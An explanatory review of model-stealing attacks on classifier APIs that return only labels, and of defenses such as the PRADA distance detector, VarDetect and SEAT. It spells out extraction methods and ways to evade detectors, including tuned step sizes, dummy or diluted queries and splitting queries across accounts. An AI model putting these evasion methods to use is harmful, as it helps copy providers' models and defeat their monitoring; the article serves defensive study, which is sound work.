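# Defenses against model stealing when an API returns only labels

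## What can a defender still do when an API returns only labels?

Model extraction, also called model stealing, means training a copy of a machine-learning model on the outputs it returns for chosen inputs. The usual target is a classifier that a company keeps on its own servers and offers through an application programming interface (API). A customer sends an input, such as a photograph, and receives a prediction. According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell this kind of access, typically charging per query. The customer never sees the model's architecture or parameters, but the service has to return predictions, and anyone who collects enough of them has a labelled training set.

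The model behind the API is the victim model, and the copy is the surrogate model. The victim computes a score for every class. An API may return all these scores or only a hard label, which names the top class. One family of defenses blurs or rounds the scores to make them less useful for training a surrogate. These defenses don't apply to hard labels, which contain no scores, so a provider that returns only hard labels needs other defenses.

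### The extraction loop

Most model-stealing attacks on neural networks follow a procedure that *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) sets out. The attacker gathers some unlabelled inputs, called seed samples, sends them to the API and trains a first surrogate model on the inputs and the API's answers. The attacker then generates new inputs, often with the help of the current surrogate, asks the API to label them, adds them to the collection and trains again. This repeats until the attacker has used up the query budget, which is the number of inputs they can send. Both the price of queries and the wish to stay unnoticed limit this budget.

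Part of the attacker's success depends on choices that the provider never sees. Juuti and colleagues trained surrogates on ten seed images per class of handwritten digits, with no further queries. With an older fixed training recipe, the surrogate matched the victim on 40.0% of test images. When they tuned the learning rate and training length by cross-validation on the same seeds, it matched on 82.9%. The attacker also does not need to know the victim's architecture. Surrogates simpler than the victim did worse in the researchers' tests, while equally or more complex ones almost always did as well or better, so an attacker who is unsure can pick a large network.

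Some attackers want a surrogate as a free replacement for a paid service, so they need accuracy, the share of inputs that the surrogate classifies correctly. Others want to use it to prepare further attacks, so they need agreement (also called fidelity), the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the victim give the same label. These further attacks typically use adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. The attacker crafts these examples on the surrogate, whose parameters are visible, and hopes that they also fool the victim.

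A surrogate's agreement with the original model can differ from its accuracy. A faithful copy of a poor model has high agreement but low accuracy, as *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) points out. *SoK* (2026), a review of extraction and other privacy attacks, notes that two models can both score well on a test and still disagree often, because they generalise differently. Agreement also depends on the inputs used to measure it. In the digit experiments of Juuti and colleagues, an older attack that queries random points and then searches for the boundaries between them produced the surrogate with the best agreement on random noise. On real digits, the same surrogate's agreement was 6.3% after 102,400 queries. A claim that a defense "halves the attacker's success" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies how success was measured and on which inputs.

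### Synthetic queries: Jacobian-based augmentation

Two attacks recur as test cases in the research on defenses, and they differ in where the queries come from. The older one constructs them. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed an attacker who holds a handful of realistic inputs and sees only hard labels. Querying with random noise did not work: surrogates trained on it failed to learn. Their alternative, Jacobian-based augmentation, alters the inputs that the attacker already has, in the directions to which the surrogate is most sensitive. If Sₜ is the attacker's set of inputs in round t, the next set is

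Sₜ₊₁ = { x + λ · sign(∇ₓ F(x)[y]) : x ∈ Sₜ } ∪ Sₜ

Here y is the victim's label for x, and F(x)[y] is the surrogate's score for that label. The gradient ∇ₓ (one row of the Jacobian matrix, hence the name) shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower this score. The attacker keeps only the sign, moves every pixel by a fixed step λ, and sends the altered image to the API for a label. The old inputs stay in the set, so it doubles each round, and n seeds become n·2ᵗ inputs after t rounds. To slow this growth, the attacker can alter only a fixed number of randomly chosen inputs in the later rounds. According to Papernot and colleagues, this lowers the surrogate's accuracy only slightly.

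The attacker computes the gradient from the surrogate model and needs only a label from the victim model, so hiding the API's scores does not weaken the attack.

Papernot and colleagues tested their model-stealing attack on MetaMind, a commercial service that trained a classifier on uploaded data and returned only labels. They uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and received a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. Starting from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, they used six rounds of augmentation to produce 6,400 inputs and trained a surrogate with 67.00% accuracy. A surrogate that started from 150 MNIST test images reached 81.20%. Although both surrogates were less accurate than MetaMind's classifier, it misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples crafted on the first and 84.24% of those crafted on the second. The method is designed to approximate the classifier's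 decision boundary, the set of points where its label changes from one class to another, and the surrogate's accuracy is a by-product.

Juuti and colleagues later extended the attack. In their implementation, each step follows the gradient of the surrogate's loss, which lowers the surrogate's confidence in the current label and moves the input towards the nearest other class. They noticed that successive steps tend to produce similar inputs, whose labels add little new information. Their own variant steps towards a randomly chosen class instead. With 102,400 queries on MNIST, the original attack reached 95.1% agreement and the variant 97.9%. On German traffic signs, which have 43 classes and more varied pictures, the original attack reached 16.9% and the variant 47.6% with about 110,000 queries, while random colour changes reached 62.5%. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on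 Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) accordingly describes Jacobian-based attacks as successful only on small datasets. When a defense is tested against this attack on anything harder than digits, the attack may fail even without the defense.

### Natural data: Knockoff Nets

The second attack, *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019), uses existing photographs instead of constructing its own inputs. The attacker has no training data from the victim and doesn't know the victim's architecture or even what its classes mean. The attacker downloads a large public collection of photographs, sends a random sample of them to the API, and trains a network on the answers. This network has already learned general visual features from ImageNet, a public set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

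Orekondy and colleagues attacked four classifiers with 60,000 ImageNet photographs each. In these runs the API returned full scores.

| Victim's task | Victim's classes also found in ImageNet | Victim's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 42% | 78.8% | 75.4% |
| 200 bird species | 1% | 76.5% | 68.0% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 15% | 74.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 0% | 58.1% | 47.7% |

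The bird classifier's result is surprising because nearly all its species are missing from the attacker's photographs. Most queries were therefore out-of-distribution inputs, unlike anything the victim had learned to classify. A bird classifier shown a lorry must still name a bird, and its choice reveals something about which shapes and colours it links with which species. With tens of thousands of these answers, the attacker can train a usable copy.

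A refined version of the attack learns which categories of photograph to send. It rewards pictures on which the victim is confident, pictures that bring in neglected classes, and pictures on which the surrogate is still wrong. With ImageNet queries, this raised accuracy by 0.8 to 3.4 points on three of the four tasks and lowered it on the eye images. The reward for confidence needs scores because it is the gap between the victim's top two probabilities. The plain version of the attack samples photographs at random, so it works unchanged against an API that returns only labels.

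The attack is also inexpensive. Orekondy and colleagues cite prices of one to two dollars per thousand queries, at which 60,000 queries cost $60 to $120, and they report making a reasonable copy of a commercial face-analysis API for about $30. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses the method as one of its two standard attacks. Juuti and colleagues, who trained their own victims and surrogates from scratch, note that in attacks like Knockoff Nets both networks start from ImageNet models, which helps the attacker. A victim without that shared starting point might be harder to copy than the table suggests.

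### Why withholding scores does not stop extraction

Ordinary supervised learning uses hard labels. People routinely train image classifiers on pictures tagged "dog" or "cat", and an attacker can get those tags from an API instead of a human annotator. Scores give more information per query because they also show how close an input is to a boundary, while a label shows only which side it is on. With enough labels on both sides, the attacker can still locate the boundary, so returning only labels means the attack needs more queries.

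Experiments differ on how much an attacker's surrogate suffers when the API returns only labels. Juuti and colleagues trained surrogates on seed images alone, once with labels and once with full probabilities, and found that probabilities had "nearly no effect on agreement", raising it by between 0 and 3 percentage points. Orekondy and colleagues found a larger effect. Against the classifier for 256 kinds of object, surrogates trained on labels alone reached 0.76 to 0.84 times the accuracy of those trained on full scores, at every query budget they tried. The difference probably comes from the queries. Juuti's attacker sent digits to a digit classifier, where the top class carries nearly all the information. When a photograph fits none of the 256 classes, much of the information is in the scores of the lower-ranked classes, which a label leaves out.

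That explanation does not cover every case. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the attacker copied a classifier of medical images using queries from quite different image sets. The surrogate trained on hard labels was slightly more accurate than the one trained on scores, at 36.32% against 34.69%. The victim's accuracy was 85.72%, so both copies were poor and the difference may be noise. Scores do seem to help at small query budgets. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025), whose attack creates its queries with an image generator, reports better surrogates with probabilities than with labels. None of these experiments shows an attack that works with scores but fails without them.

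Withholding scores does more against attackers who want adversarial examples, though much of the attack still works. With 50 seed images per class, Juuti and colleagues measured how often an example crafted to make the surrogate predict a particular wrong class also made the victim predict that class. On digits, the rate was 16% when the API returned only labels and 20% when it returned probabilities. On traffic signs, the rates were 25% and 35%. When any wrong class counted as a success, the rate on digits was 48% with labels and 65% with probabilities.

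Cryptographers have also tried to recover a network's parameters directly. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, showed that an earlier method for computing the weights from hard labels can become exponentially harder as the network gets deeper, because some neurons almost never switch off and the attacker has to find inputs where they do. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) then carried out a complete recovery in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. The recovered networks gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of inputs. The originals had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, far smaller than commercial networks, so surrogate training remains the practical threat for now.

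In some settings, attackers can now steal a model with far fewer queries. In *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) attacked networks that classify the nodes of a graph, using an API that returned only class labels. Their attacker first obtains an encoder, the part of the network that turns each node into a list of numbers, without querying the victim. For some graphs, an encoder with random weights is good enough. The attacker then sorts the available nodes into as many clusters as there are queries allowed, asks for the label of one node from each cluster, and trains a small classifier on the answers. On the Physics dataset, 100 queries produced a surrogate with 91% accuracy. The best earlier method needed about 5,000 queries and access to the victim's internal outputs.

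The result is less general than it sounds. Podhajski and colleagues assume that the attacker holds unlabelled data from the same source as the victim's training data. They also cite earlier work in which a random encoder with a trained classifier on top reached 93.7% on Physics without any victim, which suggests that the task was easy and that the victim contributed little beyond 100 labels. But many commercial tasks may also be easy for an attacker with the right data, and a query limit would have to be very low to hinder the attack on those tasks.

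### What the defender can still change

A provider that returns only labels can still monitor queries and refuse clients whose behaviour looks like extraction. The detector PRADA, for example, flags such clients by testing the distances between their queries. The danger is a false positive, where the provider mistakes an honest client for an attacker.

The defender also decides which label to return. For instance, it might give wrong answers to out-of-distribution inputs or flip labels close to the decision boundary. Hard labels make the defender's position worse here. A provider who returns scores can distort them without changing the top class, so a customer who wants only the class notices nothing. With a hard label, any change is a wrong answer, and if it reaches an honest customer, it lowers benign accuracy, which is the accuracy honest users get with the defense switched on.

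A defender can charge more for queries or require the client to perform a computation before the API replies. Both measures leave the labels unchanged, but they also burden honest customers unless the provider can tell them apart from attackers.

The last option is to prepare for a dispute in case theft succeeds. The provider arranges for any surrogate to inherit some odd behaviour, such as secretly chosen labels on a set of inputs called the trigger set. If a suspicious model appears, the provider queries it with those inputs and compares its answers with the secret labels. This kind of mark doesn't prevent copying, and it helps only if the thief makes the surrogate available for others to query.

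### What every result assumes about the attacker

Published results for all these defenses depend on assumptions about the attacker, which vary most in how much task data the attacker has. Juuti and colleagues found that high agreement required natural seed samples. Before any synthetic queries, going from 5 to 50 seeds per class raised agreement by 23 points on digits, to 93%, and by 29 points on traffic signs, to 47%. The attacker in Knockoff Nets has no task data and uses public photographs instead. Other attacks need no photographs because they train a generator to create their queries, but they need millions of queries where Knockoff Nets needs thousands, according to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*. An attacker with plenty of unlabelled task data is the hardest to stop, because each query could have come from an honest customer and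 a defense that looks for unusual inputs won't detect it.

A detector that keeps a separate history for each client assumes that all of an attacker's queries come from one account. An attacker who spreads 60,000 queries over 600 accounts sends only 100 from each. Whether the provider can link those accounts depends on payment records and network addresses, which experiments on image classifiers rarely examine.

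Finally, the attacker may know about the defense. Juuti and colleagues invoke Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. They give their adaptive attacker full knowledge of the detector, including its supposedly secret threshold. The original versions of Jacobian-based augmentation and Knockoff Nets have no step for avoiding a detector or spotting false labels. Testing a defense only against these versions shows how well it works against an attacker who doesn't adapt, but it can be far weaker against one who does.

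## Can extraction be detected from the distances between queries?

PRADA ("Protecting Against DNN Model Stealing Attacks", where DNN stands for deep neural network) is one of the best-known detectors for model extraction. Juuti and colleagues published it together with their own attack variants. PRADA keeps a history of each client's queries and examines how far each new query lies from earlier ones, rather than trying to decide whether any single query is malicious. It uses only the inputs and the victim's predicted classes, so it works equally well when the API returns only hard labels. It doesn't require the victim's training data or examples of attacks.

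### Why distances might reveal an attack

The distance between two random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, almost follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). An image is a point in such a space, with one coordinate per pixel and limits at black and white. Juuti and colleagues expect an honest client to draw queries from one consistent source and the distances between those queries to form a bell curve too.

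The evidence for the bell curve is empirical. Juuti and colleagues plotted the distances for 200 benign digit queries, and for 600 Belgian traffic signs sent to a classifier of German ones, and both plots were close to normal. The geometry does not prove that the distances will follow this shape, because it concerns two random points. PRADA measures the distance from each query to the nearest of many earlier ones, and real photographs are not random points.

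Constructed queries produce a different pattern of distances. An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and Jacobian-based augmentation changes each one by the same amount λ, so the altered image is √(784λ²) = 28λ away from the original, whichever digit it shows. (The distance is shorter if some pixels are already fully black or white and cannot change further.) Hundreds of these queries produce a tall spike at one distance, plus a few scattered values from the natural seed images. Juuti and colleagues found such spikes in every attack they examined.

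### The algorithm

Suppose a client sends an input x and the victim assigns it to class c. PRADA finds the distance from x to the closest stored input from the same client and the same class:

d_min(x) = min { ‖x − y‖ : y ∈ G_c }

For images, the distance is Euclidean. The result goes into a list D of distances for all of the client's queries, whatever their class.

The growing set G_c holds only some of the earlier queries in class c, which saves memory and time. The first query in a class enters the set automatically and adds nothing to D. Each later query joins only if its d_min is above a threshold T_c, which is the mean minus one standard deviation of the distances recorded for the queries already in the set. The first query's distance counts as 0 in this calculation, and T_c never decreases. Near-duplicates therefore stay out of the growing set, although their distances still go into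 D.

Once D contains more than 100 distances, PRADA tests after every query whether they look normal. It first drops any distance more than three standard deviations from the mean. Only about 0.3% of values in a normal distribution lie that far out, so this step changes an honest record very little and makes a false alarm from one freak image less likely. PRADA then computes the Shapiro-Wilk statistic on the n distances that remain:

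W = (Σ aᵢ d₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (dᵢ − d̄)²

Here d₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance and d̄ is the mean. The constants aᵢ depend on where the i-th smallest of n values would typically fall in a normal sample. W lies between 0 and 1, and is close to 1 when the sorted distances are spaced like a normal sample. PRADA raises an alarm if W falls below a threshold δ, which the provider chooses.

Multiplying every distance by the same factor leaves W unchanged, so PRADA responds to the shape of the distances' distribution, not to whether the queries lie close together. The alarm can switch off if later queries bring W back above δ.

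### A worked example

The following distances are made up. A client sends eleven images, and the victim labels all of them "7". The first has no earlier image to be compared with, so the eleven images give ten distances. PRADA would need more than 100 distances, but the arithmetic is the same.

An honest client's distances, sorted, might be 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11 and 12. Their mean is 9, and their squared deviations from it add up to 30. For ten values, the constants for the five largest distances, starting with the largest, are 0.5739, 0.3291, 0.2141, 0.1224 and 0.0399. The five smallest, starting with the smallest, have the same constants with minus signs. The weighted sum of the distances is 5.43, so W = 5.43² / 30 = 0.98.

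An attacker sends four genuine sevens and then seven altered copies of them. The second, third and fourth genuine images lie at distances 9, 10 and 8 from the nearest earlier image. The growing set's recorded distances are then 0, 9, 10 and 8, with a mean of 6.75 and a standard deviation of 3.96, so T_c is 2.79. Each altered copy lies at distance 2 from its original, which is below T_c, so PRADA records the distance without storing the image. D now contains seven 2s, an 8, a 9 and a 10. The squared deviations add up to 104.9 and the weighted sum is 8.18, so W = 8.18² / 104.9 = 0.64.

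With δ at 0.95, the honest client passes and the attacker triggers the alarm. But the attacker would also have passed if the copies had been 6 to 12 away from their originals, mostly around 9.

### Detection on digits and traffic signs

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on their classifiers for MNIST digits and German traffic signs (the GTSRB dataset). They replayed each attack one query at a time and recorded when PRADA first raised an alarm. T-RND is their name for the variant of Jacobian-based augmentation that steps towards a randomly chosen class.

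| Victim and threshold | Jacobian-based augmentation | T-RND | Random colour changes | Random points, then boundary search | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, δ = 0.95 | 120 | 140 | not run | 5,560 | 0.0% |
| Digits, δ = 0.96 | 120 | 130 | not run | 5,560 | 0.0% |
| Signs, δ = 0.87 | 430 | missed | 550 | 5,020 | 0.0% |
| Signs, δ = 0.90 | 430 | missed | 480 | 5,020 | 0.6% |
| Signs, δ = 0.94 | 430 | 440 | 440 | 5,020 | 0.1%, without road-sign sequences |

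Most alarms come soon after the attacker switches from seed images to constructed ones. With ten seeds per class, the switch happens after 100 queries on digits and 430 on signs. The boundary-search attack takes much longer to detect because it begins with thousands of random points, but it barely copies networks of this size.

By the time the alarm is raised, the attacker already has labels for the seeds. On digits, training on the seeds alone gives 82.9% agreement with the victim, so even immediate detection reduces agreement by only 15 points. On traffic signs, the seeds give 32.0%, and immediate detection reduces agreement by about 30 points. Detection does more to prevent adversarial examples. The share of examples that made the victim predict the attacker's chosen class rose from 6.5% with seeds alone to 39.3% after the full T-RND attack on digits, and from 16.9% to 84.8% on signs.

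### Counting false alarms

Juuti and colleagues simulated each honest client by drawing 6,000 images at random from a dataset and sending them one by one. The digit classifier received MNIST digits, US Postal Service digits or random noise. The sign classifier received German signs, Belgian signs or random noise. They simulated five clients for each of these six combinations, 30 in all. They split each client's queries into 120 chunks of 50 and counted each chunk with at least one alarm as a false positive.

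The percentages in the table are therefore shares of chunks. A provider that blocks clients at the first alarm needs to know the share of clients who trigger one, which can be much higher. If 0.6% of chunks triggered alarms at random, about half of all honest clients would trigger one within 6,000 queries, but if nearly all the alarms came from one unusual kind of client, most of the others would never trigger one.

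The zero false-positive counts also partly reflect how the threshold was chosen. Juuti and colleagues recommend setting δ to the highest value that raises no alarms during a trial period with only honest queries. They chose 0.96 and 0.87 using the same simulated clients they used to count false positives, so new customers with different habits could still trigger alarms.

PRADA had particular difficulty with one kind of honest client, a self-driving car that photographs the same road sign repeatedly as it approaches. Juuti and colleagues simulated this with 207 sequences of 30 photographs, each sequence showing one sign from decreasing distances, and shuffled the order of the sequences in each of five runs. Photographs within a sequence are close together, but the distance between queries jumps when the next sign appears. These distances resemble those produced by an attacker who makes small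 alterations to a few seeds.

With PRADA's threshold δ set to 0.87, the car triggers no alarm, but PRADA misses T-RND. At δ = 0.94, PRADA detects T-RND after 440 queries, but the car triggers many false alarms, and the researchers left the car out when they calculated the 0.1% rate. No threshold they report for traffic signs detects T-RND without also raising false alarms on the car.

The paper's abstract claims that PRADA "can detect all prior model extraction attacks with no false positives". "Prior" here means Jacobian-based augmentation and the boundary-search attack, and the results support the claim for these two. It doesn't cover T-RND, which was new in the same paper, or attacks that use large collections of natural images, which the paper mentions but treats as a different threat. The paper later concedes that PRADA "perhaps cannot be reliably deployed in all scenarios". In slides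 for their 2019 conference talk, Juuti and colleagues called robust detection "still an open problem".

### Evasion by step size

T-RND escaped detection on traffic signs because it used a large step size, λ = 64/255, about two and a half times the step in the original attack. At that size, the altered images are about as far from earlier queries as natural traffic signs are from each other, so the distances look normal.

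The researchers had chosen the large step because it produced better adversarial examples. The same T-RND attack on signs reached the 84.8% success rate given above, so an attacker who wants adversarial examples can evade PRADA at δ = 0.87 without making them less successful. An attacker who wants agreement does face a trade-off, because larger steps lowered agreement on signs.

Juuti and colleagues suggest that tuning λ to avoid detection may make the surrogate worse, since the step that best evades detection need not be best for extraction. But they did not test this at the stricter thresholds by finding a step that passes δ = 0.94 on signs or 0.96 on digits, running the whole attack with it and testing the surrogate. They also did not try drawing a new λ for each image, which would spread the distances out instead of concentrating them at one value.

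### Evasion by dummy queries

An attacker can also add dummy queries whose only purpose is to make D look normally distributed. The victim must assign each dummy to the intended class, so that PRADA compares it with the right growing set, and the dummy's distance to the nearest image in that set must fill a gap in the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated how many dummies their adaptive attacker would need.

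| Victim | Attack | Attack queries | Dummy queries | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Jacobian-based augmentation | 1,600 | 14,274 | 890% |
| Digits | T-RND | 1,600 | 4,764 | 300% |
| Digits | Boundary search | 10,000 | 79,980 | 800% |
| Signs | Jacobian-based augmentation | 6,680 | 41,160 | 620% |
| Signs | T-RND (δ = 0.94) | 6,680 | 19,986 | 300% |
| Signs | Random colour changes | 6,680 | 39,972 | 600% |
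| Signs | Boundary search | 10,000 | 99,990 | 1,000% |

At the one to two dollars per thousand queries that Orekondy and colleagues cite, 41,160 dummies cost only $41 to $82. Creating the dummies is harder than paying for them. Juuti and colleagues made their estimates by adding suitable distances directly to D, without creating images that would produce those distances, and they call the results a lower bound.

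The researchers then tried to create real dummy queries, but every strategy failed. They first used random noise, then natural images of the right class with noise added, but both times the distances for the dummies and the attack queries formed two separate peaks. Restricting the dummies to distances within one or two standard deviations of the mean didn't help. Finally, they submitted a candidate only if it would keep W at or above δ, but after about 50 dummies they had to search through thousands of candidates to find the next one.

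Therefore, none of the dummy-query strategies tested in the experiment evaded detection. This doesn't show that evasion is impractical, because all of them relied on noise. An attacker with a large stock of real images could use them unaltered as dummies, which the researchers do not report trying.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested dilution with real queries on a version of PRADA adapted to the traffic of a language-model API. They turned each text query into a vector and tested windows of 1,500 queries. The adapted PRADA flagged 77.8% of windows when every query came from an attacker, 58.2% when one in four did, and 25.4% when one in ten did. It also flagged 7.3% of windows that contained only honest queries.

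If one query in ten is an attack query, the attacker sends nine harmless queries for each useful one, or 900% extra, which is within the range Juuti and colleagues estimated. The harmless queries here were real text, so the test avoids the main weakness of the earlier estimate. However, the adapted detector already missed more than a fifth of undiluted attacks, so the rates may not apply to images. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, report that mixing in ordinary traffic defeats distance tests even when the provider pools the queries of all its clients. The sample configuration they print dilutes the attack far more heavily, making 99% of the traffic harmless. They also split attacks across many accounts, which prevents a per-client test from collecting enough distances.

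### Natural-data attacks

An attacker who sends unaltered photographs, as in Knockoff Nets, creates no artificial spacing between queries. *ACTIVETHIEF* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) introduced an attack of this kind and tested it against PRADA. The attacker first sends a random sample from a public collection, here 100,000 shrunken ImageNet pictures, and trains a surrogate on the victim's labels. The surrogate then predicts a class for every remaining picture, and these predictions guide which pictures the attacker sends next.

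In their most successful version for images, the attacker first looks for pictures close to the surrogate's decision boundary, where a tiny alteration would change the surrogate's answer. From these, the attacker picks the ones whose predictions differ most from those of pictures already sent, to avoid redundancy. The attacker uses the alteration only to measure how close the boundary is and sends the victim the original picture, which gives some of the benefit of constructed queries without sending any.

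With 30,000 queries and an API that returned only labels, the attack reached 98.18% agreement on digits, 86.71% on traffic signs and 78.36% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten everyday categories. Choosing pictures at random gave 97.36%, 83.84% and 76.82%, so most of the success came from using natural pictures rather than from how the attack selected them.

PRADA stopped Jacobian-based augmentation after 210 queries on digits, 380 on CIFAR-10 and 710 on signs. It raised no alarm during the 30,000 ActiveThief queries on any of the three datasets, and histograms of the distances between those queries stayed roughly normal throughout.

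In *Supplementary material for ACTIVETHIEF*, Pal and colleagues report a threshold of δ = 0.9 for all experiments. This is lower than the thresholds Juuti and colleagues used, which were 0.95 and 0.96 on digits and the 0.94 they needed to catch T-RND on signs. Pal and colleagues don't report the values of W for their attack, so it might have gone undetected at 0.9 but been detected at 0.96.

*FDINet* (2023), which proposes a competing detector, largely fills this gap. It ran PRADA's official code with thresholds from 0.91 to 0.97 and generated 50,000 queries for each attack. The table gives the share of 500-query batches that PRADA flagged.

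| Victim's task | δ | Jacobian-based augmentation | Knockoff Nets | ActiveThief | Honest queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.97 | 100% | 28% | 39% | 36% |
| Traffic signs | 0.93 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 9% |
| Faces | 0.95 | 100% | 3% | 1% | 6% |
| Skin lesions | 0.91 | 98% | 28% | 26% | 1% |

On the first three tasks, PRADA flagged natural-data attacks about as often as honest queries, or less often, so an alarm would not help the provider identify them. On the skin-lesion task, however, a Knockoff Nets attacker sending 50,000 queries (100 batches) would trigger about 28 alarms, compared with about one for an honest client sending the same number. A provider that counted alarms over a long period could tell the two apart on this task, but by then the attacker would have collected many labels.

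*FDINet* also reports that PRADA detects nothing in batches of 50 queries. This is expected, because PRADA doesn't run its normality test until it has more than 100 distances.

Raising δ is unlikely to solve the problem. *D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared W for honest queries with W for an attacker who sent natural pictures from a different task, such as photographs of clothing sent to a digit classifier. The attacker's W was only slightly lower. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, replacing 10%, 20% or 30% of the attacker's pictures with pictures from the victim's own task gave similar results. A threshold in such a narrow gap would work only if honest clients hardly differed from one another, and the road-sign sequences show that they can differ a lot.

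### Generated images

Some attackers generate their queries from scratch, and PRADA also has trouble detecting many of these. *ES Attack* (2020) describes an attack that starts from random noise and produces synthetic images for the victim to label. In its tests, PRADA detected none of the 300,000 synthetic images from the first five rounds of an attack on a digit classifier.

The paper's explanation, that the distances between the images are too small for PRADA to detect, can't be the whole reason, because W does not depend on the size of the distances. A more likely cause is that each image begins from fresh noise instead of an earlier query, so no fixed step links one query to another. Results for the two generator-based attacks in *FDINet* also suggest this. PRADA flagged between 1% and 34% of their batches, even though every image in them was artificial.

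*DiMEx* (2026) uses a diffusion image generator to produce queries that resemble natural photographs. On CIFAR-10, PRADA reduced the attack's success rate from 84.9% to 61.2%. This is a better result for the defense than most others in this group, but the attack's success rate was still nearly three quarters of the original.

### Running costs and the response to an alarm

PRADA has to store images for each client and compare every new query with the stored images of its class. Juuti and colleagues estimated that a client who sends 6,000 queries needs 1 to 30 megabytes of storage. Honest clients take up more space than detected attackers because their stored sets keep growing, though more slowly over time. In the *DiMEx* experiments, response time rose from 12.4 to 45.1 milliseconds with PRADA on, and accuracy for legitimate users fell by 2.1%. *ES Attack* calls the delay impractical for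 a commercial service.

After an alarm, the provider can block the client. It can also keep answering but return the victim model's second or third most likely class, which may make the attacker think a query has crossed the decision boundary when it hasn't. Juuti and colleagues propose both responses but don't test them.

*Dagger* (2026), an attack on graph neural networks, shows how a late alarm followed by a mild response can fail. PRADA appeared to classify every query as legitimate at first. After it raised an alarm later in the attack, the defense added random noise to some of the victim's labels, but the surrogate still performed about as well as one trained with no defense in place.

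## Do other ways of monitoring queries catch what distance tests miss?

PRADA is weakest against attackers who send real photographs, because the distances between those photographs look much like the distances between an honest client's queries. Other detectors look for different signs of an attack in the same stream of queries, and most of them work when the API returns only hard labels. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) points out that detection can't protect a model on its own, because the owner learns only that someone is stealing the model or has already stolen it.

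### Coverage of the input space

Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2018), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, tried to measure how much a client could have learned so far. (MLaaS stands for machine learning as a service.) Their monitor, Extraction Warning, estimates this in two ways. In the first, the provider trains a decision tree, a model that sorts inputs by a series of questions about their features, on the client's queries and the answers the client received. The provider then runs validation data through the tree and computes its information gain:

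IG = H(Y) − Σ (n_l / n) · H(Y_l)

H(Y) is the entropy of the class labels, or how uncertain the class is before the tree sorts the inputs. The tree sends n_l of the n validation inputs to leaf l, and H(Y_l) is the entropy that remains there. If the client's tree gains almost as much information as the victim model, the client has enough answers to build a good copy.

The second method keeps a summary of the regions of input space that the client's queries have reached. Suppose a loan model uses three yes-or-no questions, which divide all possible applicants into eight regions. A small lender whose applicants are nearly all salaried homeowners might reach only two of them, while a client who reaches all eight can reproduce the model. But a national bank would reach all eight through ordinary business. The monitor measures how much of the model a client could copy, which is only weak evidence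 of whether the client intends to copy it.

Kesarwani and colleagues tested their monitor on decision trees hosted by BigML, a commercial prediction service. Coverage is much less useful for images. Even if each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit could only be light or dark, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10²³⁶, and 60,000 queries would cover almost none of them. The tree-based estimate avoids this problem, but decision trees classify raw pixels poorly, so a tree would probably understate what a neural network could learn from the same answers.

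### Similarity to the training data

VarDetect compares a client's queries with the victim model's training data. Pal and colleagues, who had built ActiveThief, proposed it in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (2021). It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and learns to reconstruct the input from that code. Inputs with similar content tend to get similar codes. VarDetect tracks each client's codes and raises an alarm if their distribution differs too much from the one expected for honest clients.

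VarDetect, which examines the latent codes of queries, can expose an attacker whom PRADA misses. Photographs of clothing may be spaced like images of digits, but their latent codes lie in a different region. Pal and colleagues report that VarDetect separated honest users' queries from three kinds of attack input: natural images from outside the task, synthetic images, and altered versions of task images. They also report that it detected attackers who knew about it.

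The comparison still works only if the attacker lacks good data. Unaltered images from the victim's task should have the same latent codes as honest queries, because an honest client would send the same images. Honest queries can also differ from the training data. For example, Juuti and colleagues counted Belgian traffic signs sent to a German sign classifier as honest traffic, and a detector that looks for differences from German signs could flag them.

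### Near-identical queries

SEAT (Similarity Encoder by Adversarial Training) detects pairs of nearly identical queries. Zhang, Chen and Wagner (2021) train an encoder to give an image and its slightly altered copies similar codes. They search for small alterations that push the codes apart and train the encoder to keep those codes close together. The provider counts each account's pairs of queries with codes closer than a threshold, and cancels the account if there are too many.

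SEAT looks for pairs of near-identical queries, which suits it to detecting Jacobian-based augmentation, where every new query is an altered copy of an old one. An attacker who evades PRADA by tuning the step size still sends altered copies, and SEAT can match them to the originals as long as its encoder places the two close together. SEAT has far fewer pairs to find in a Knockoff Nets attack, because the queries are different photographs, which are rarely near-identical.

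Some honest clients send many pairs of similar queries. The self-driving car that Juuti and colleagues simulated takes 30 photographs of each sign, which make 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs. If the encoder matches even a tenth of these, the car produces more than 40 matching pairs per sign.

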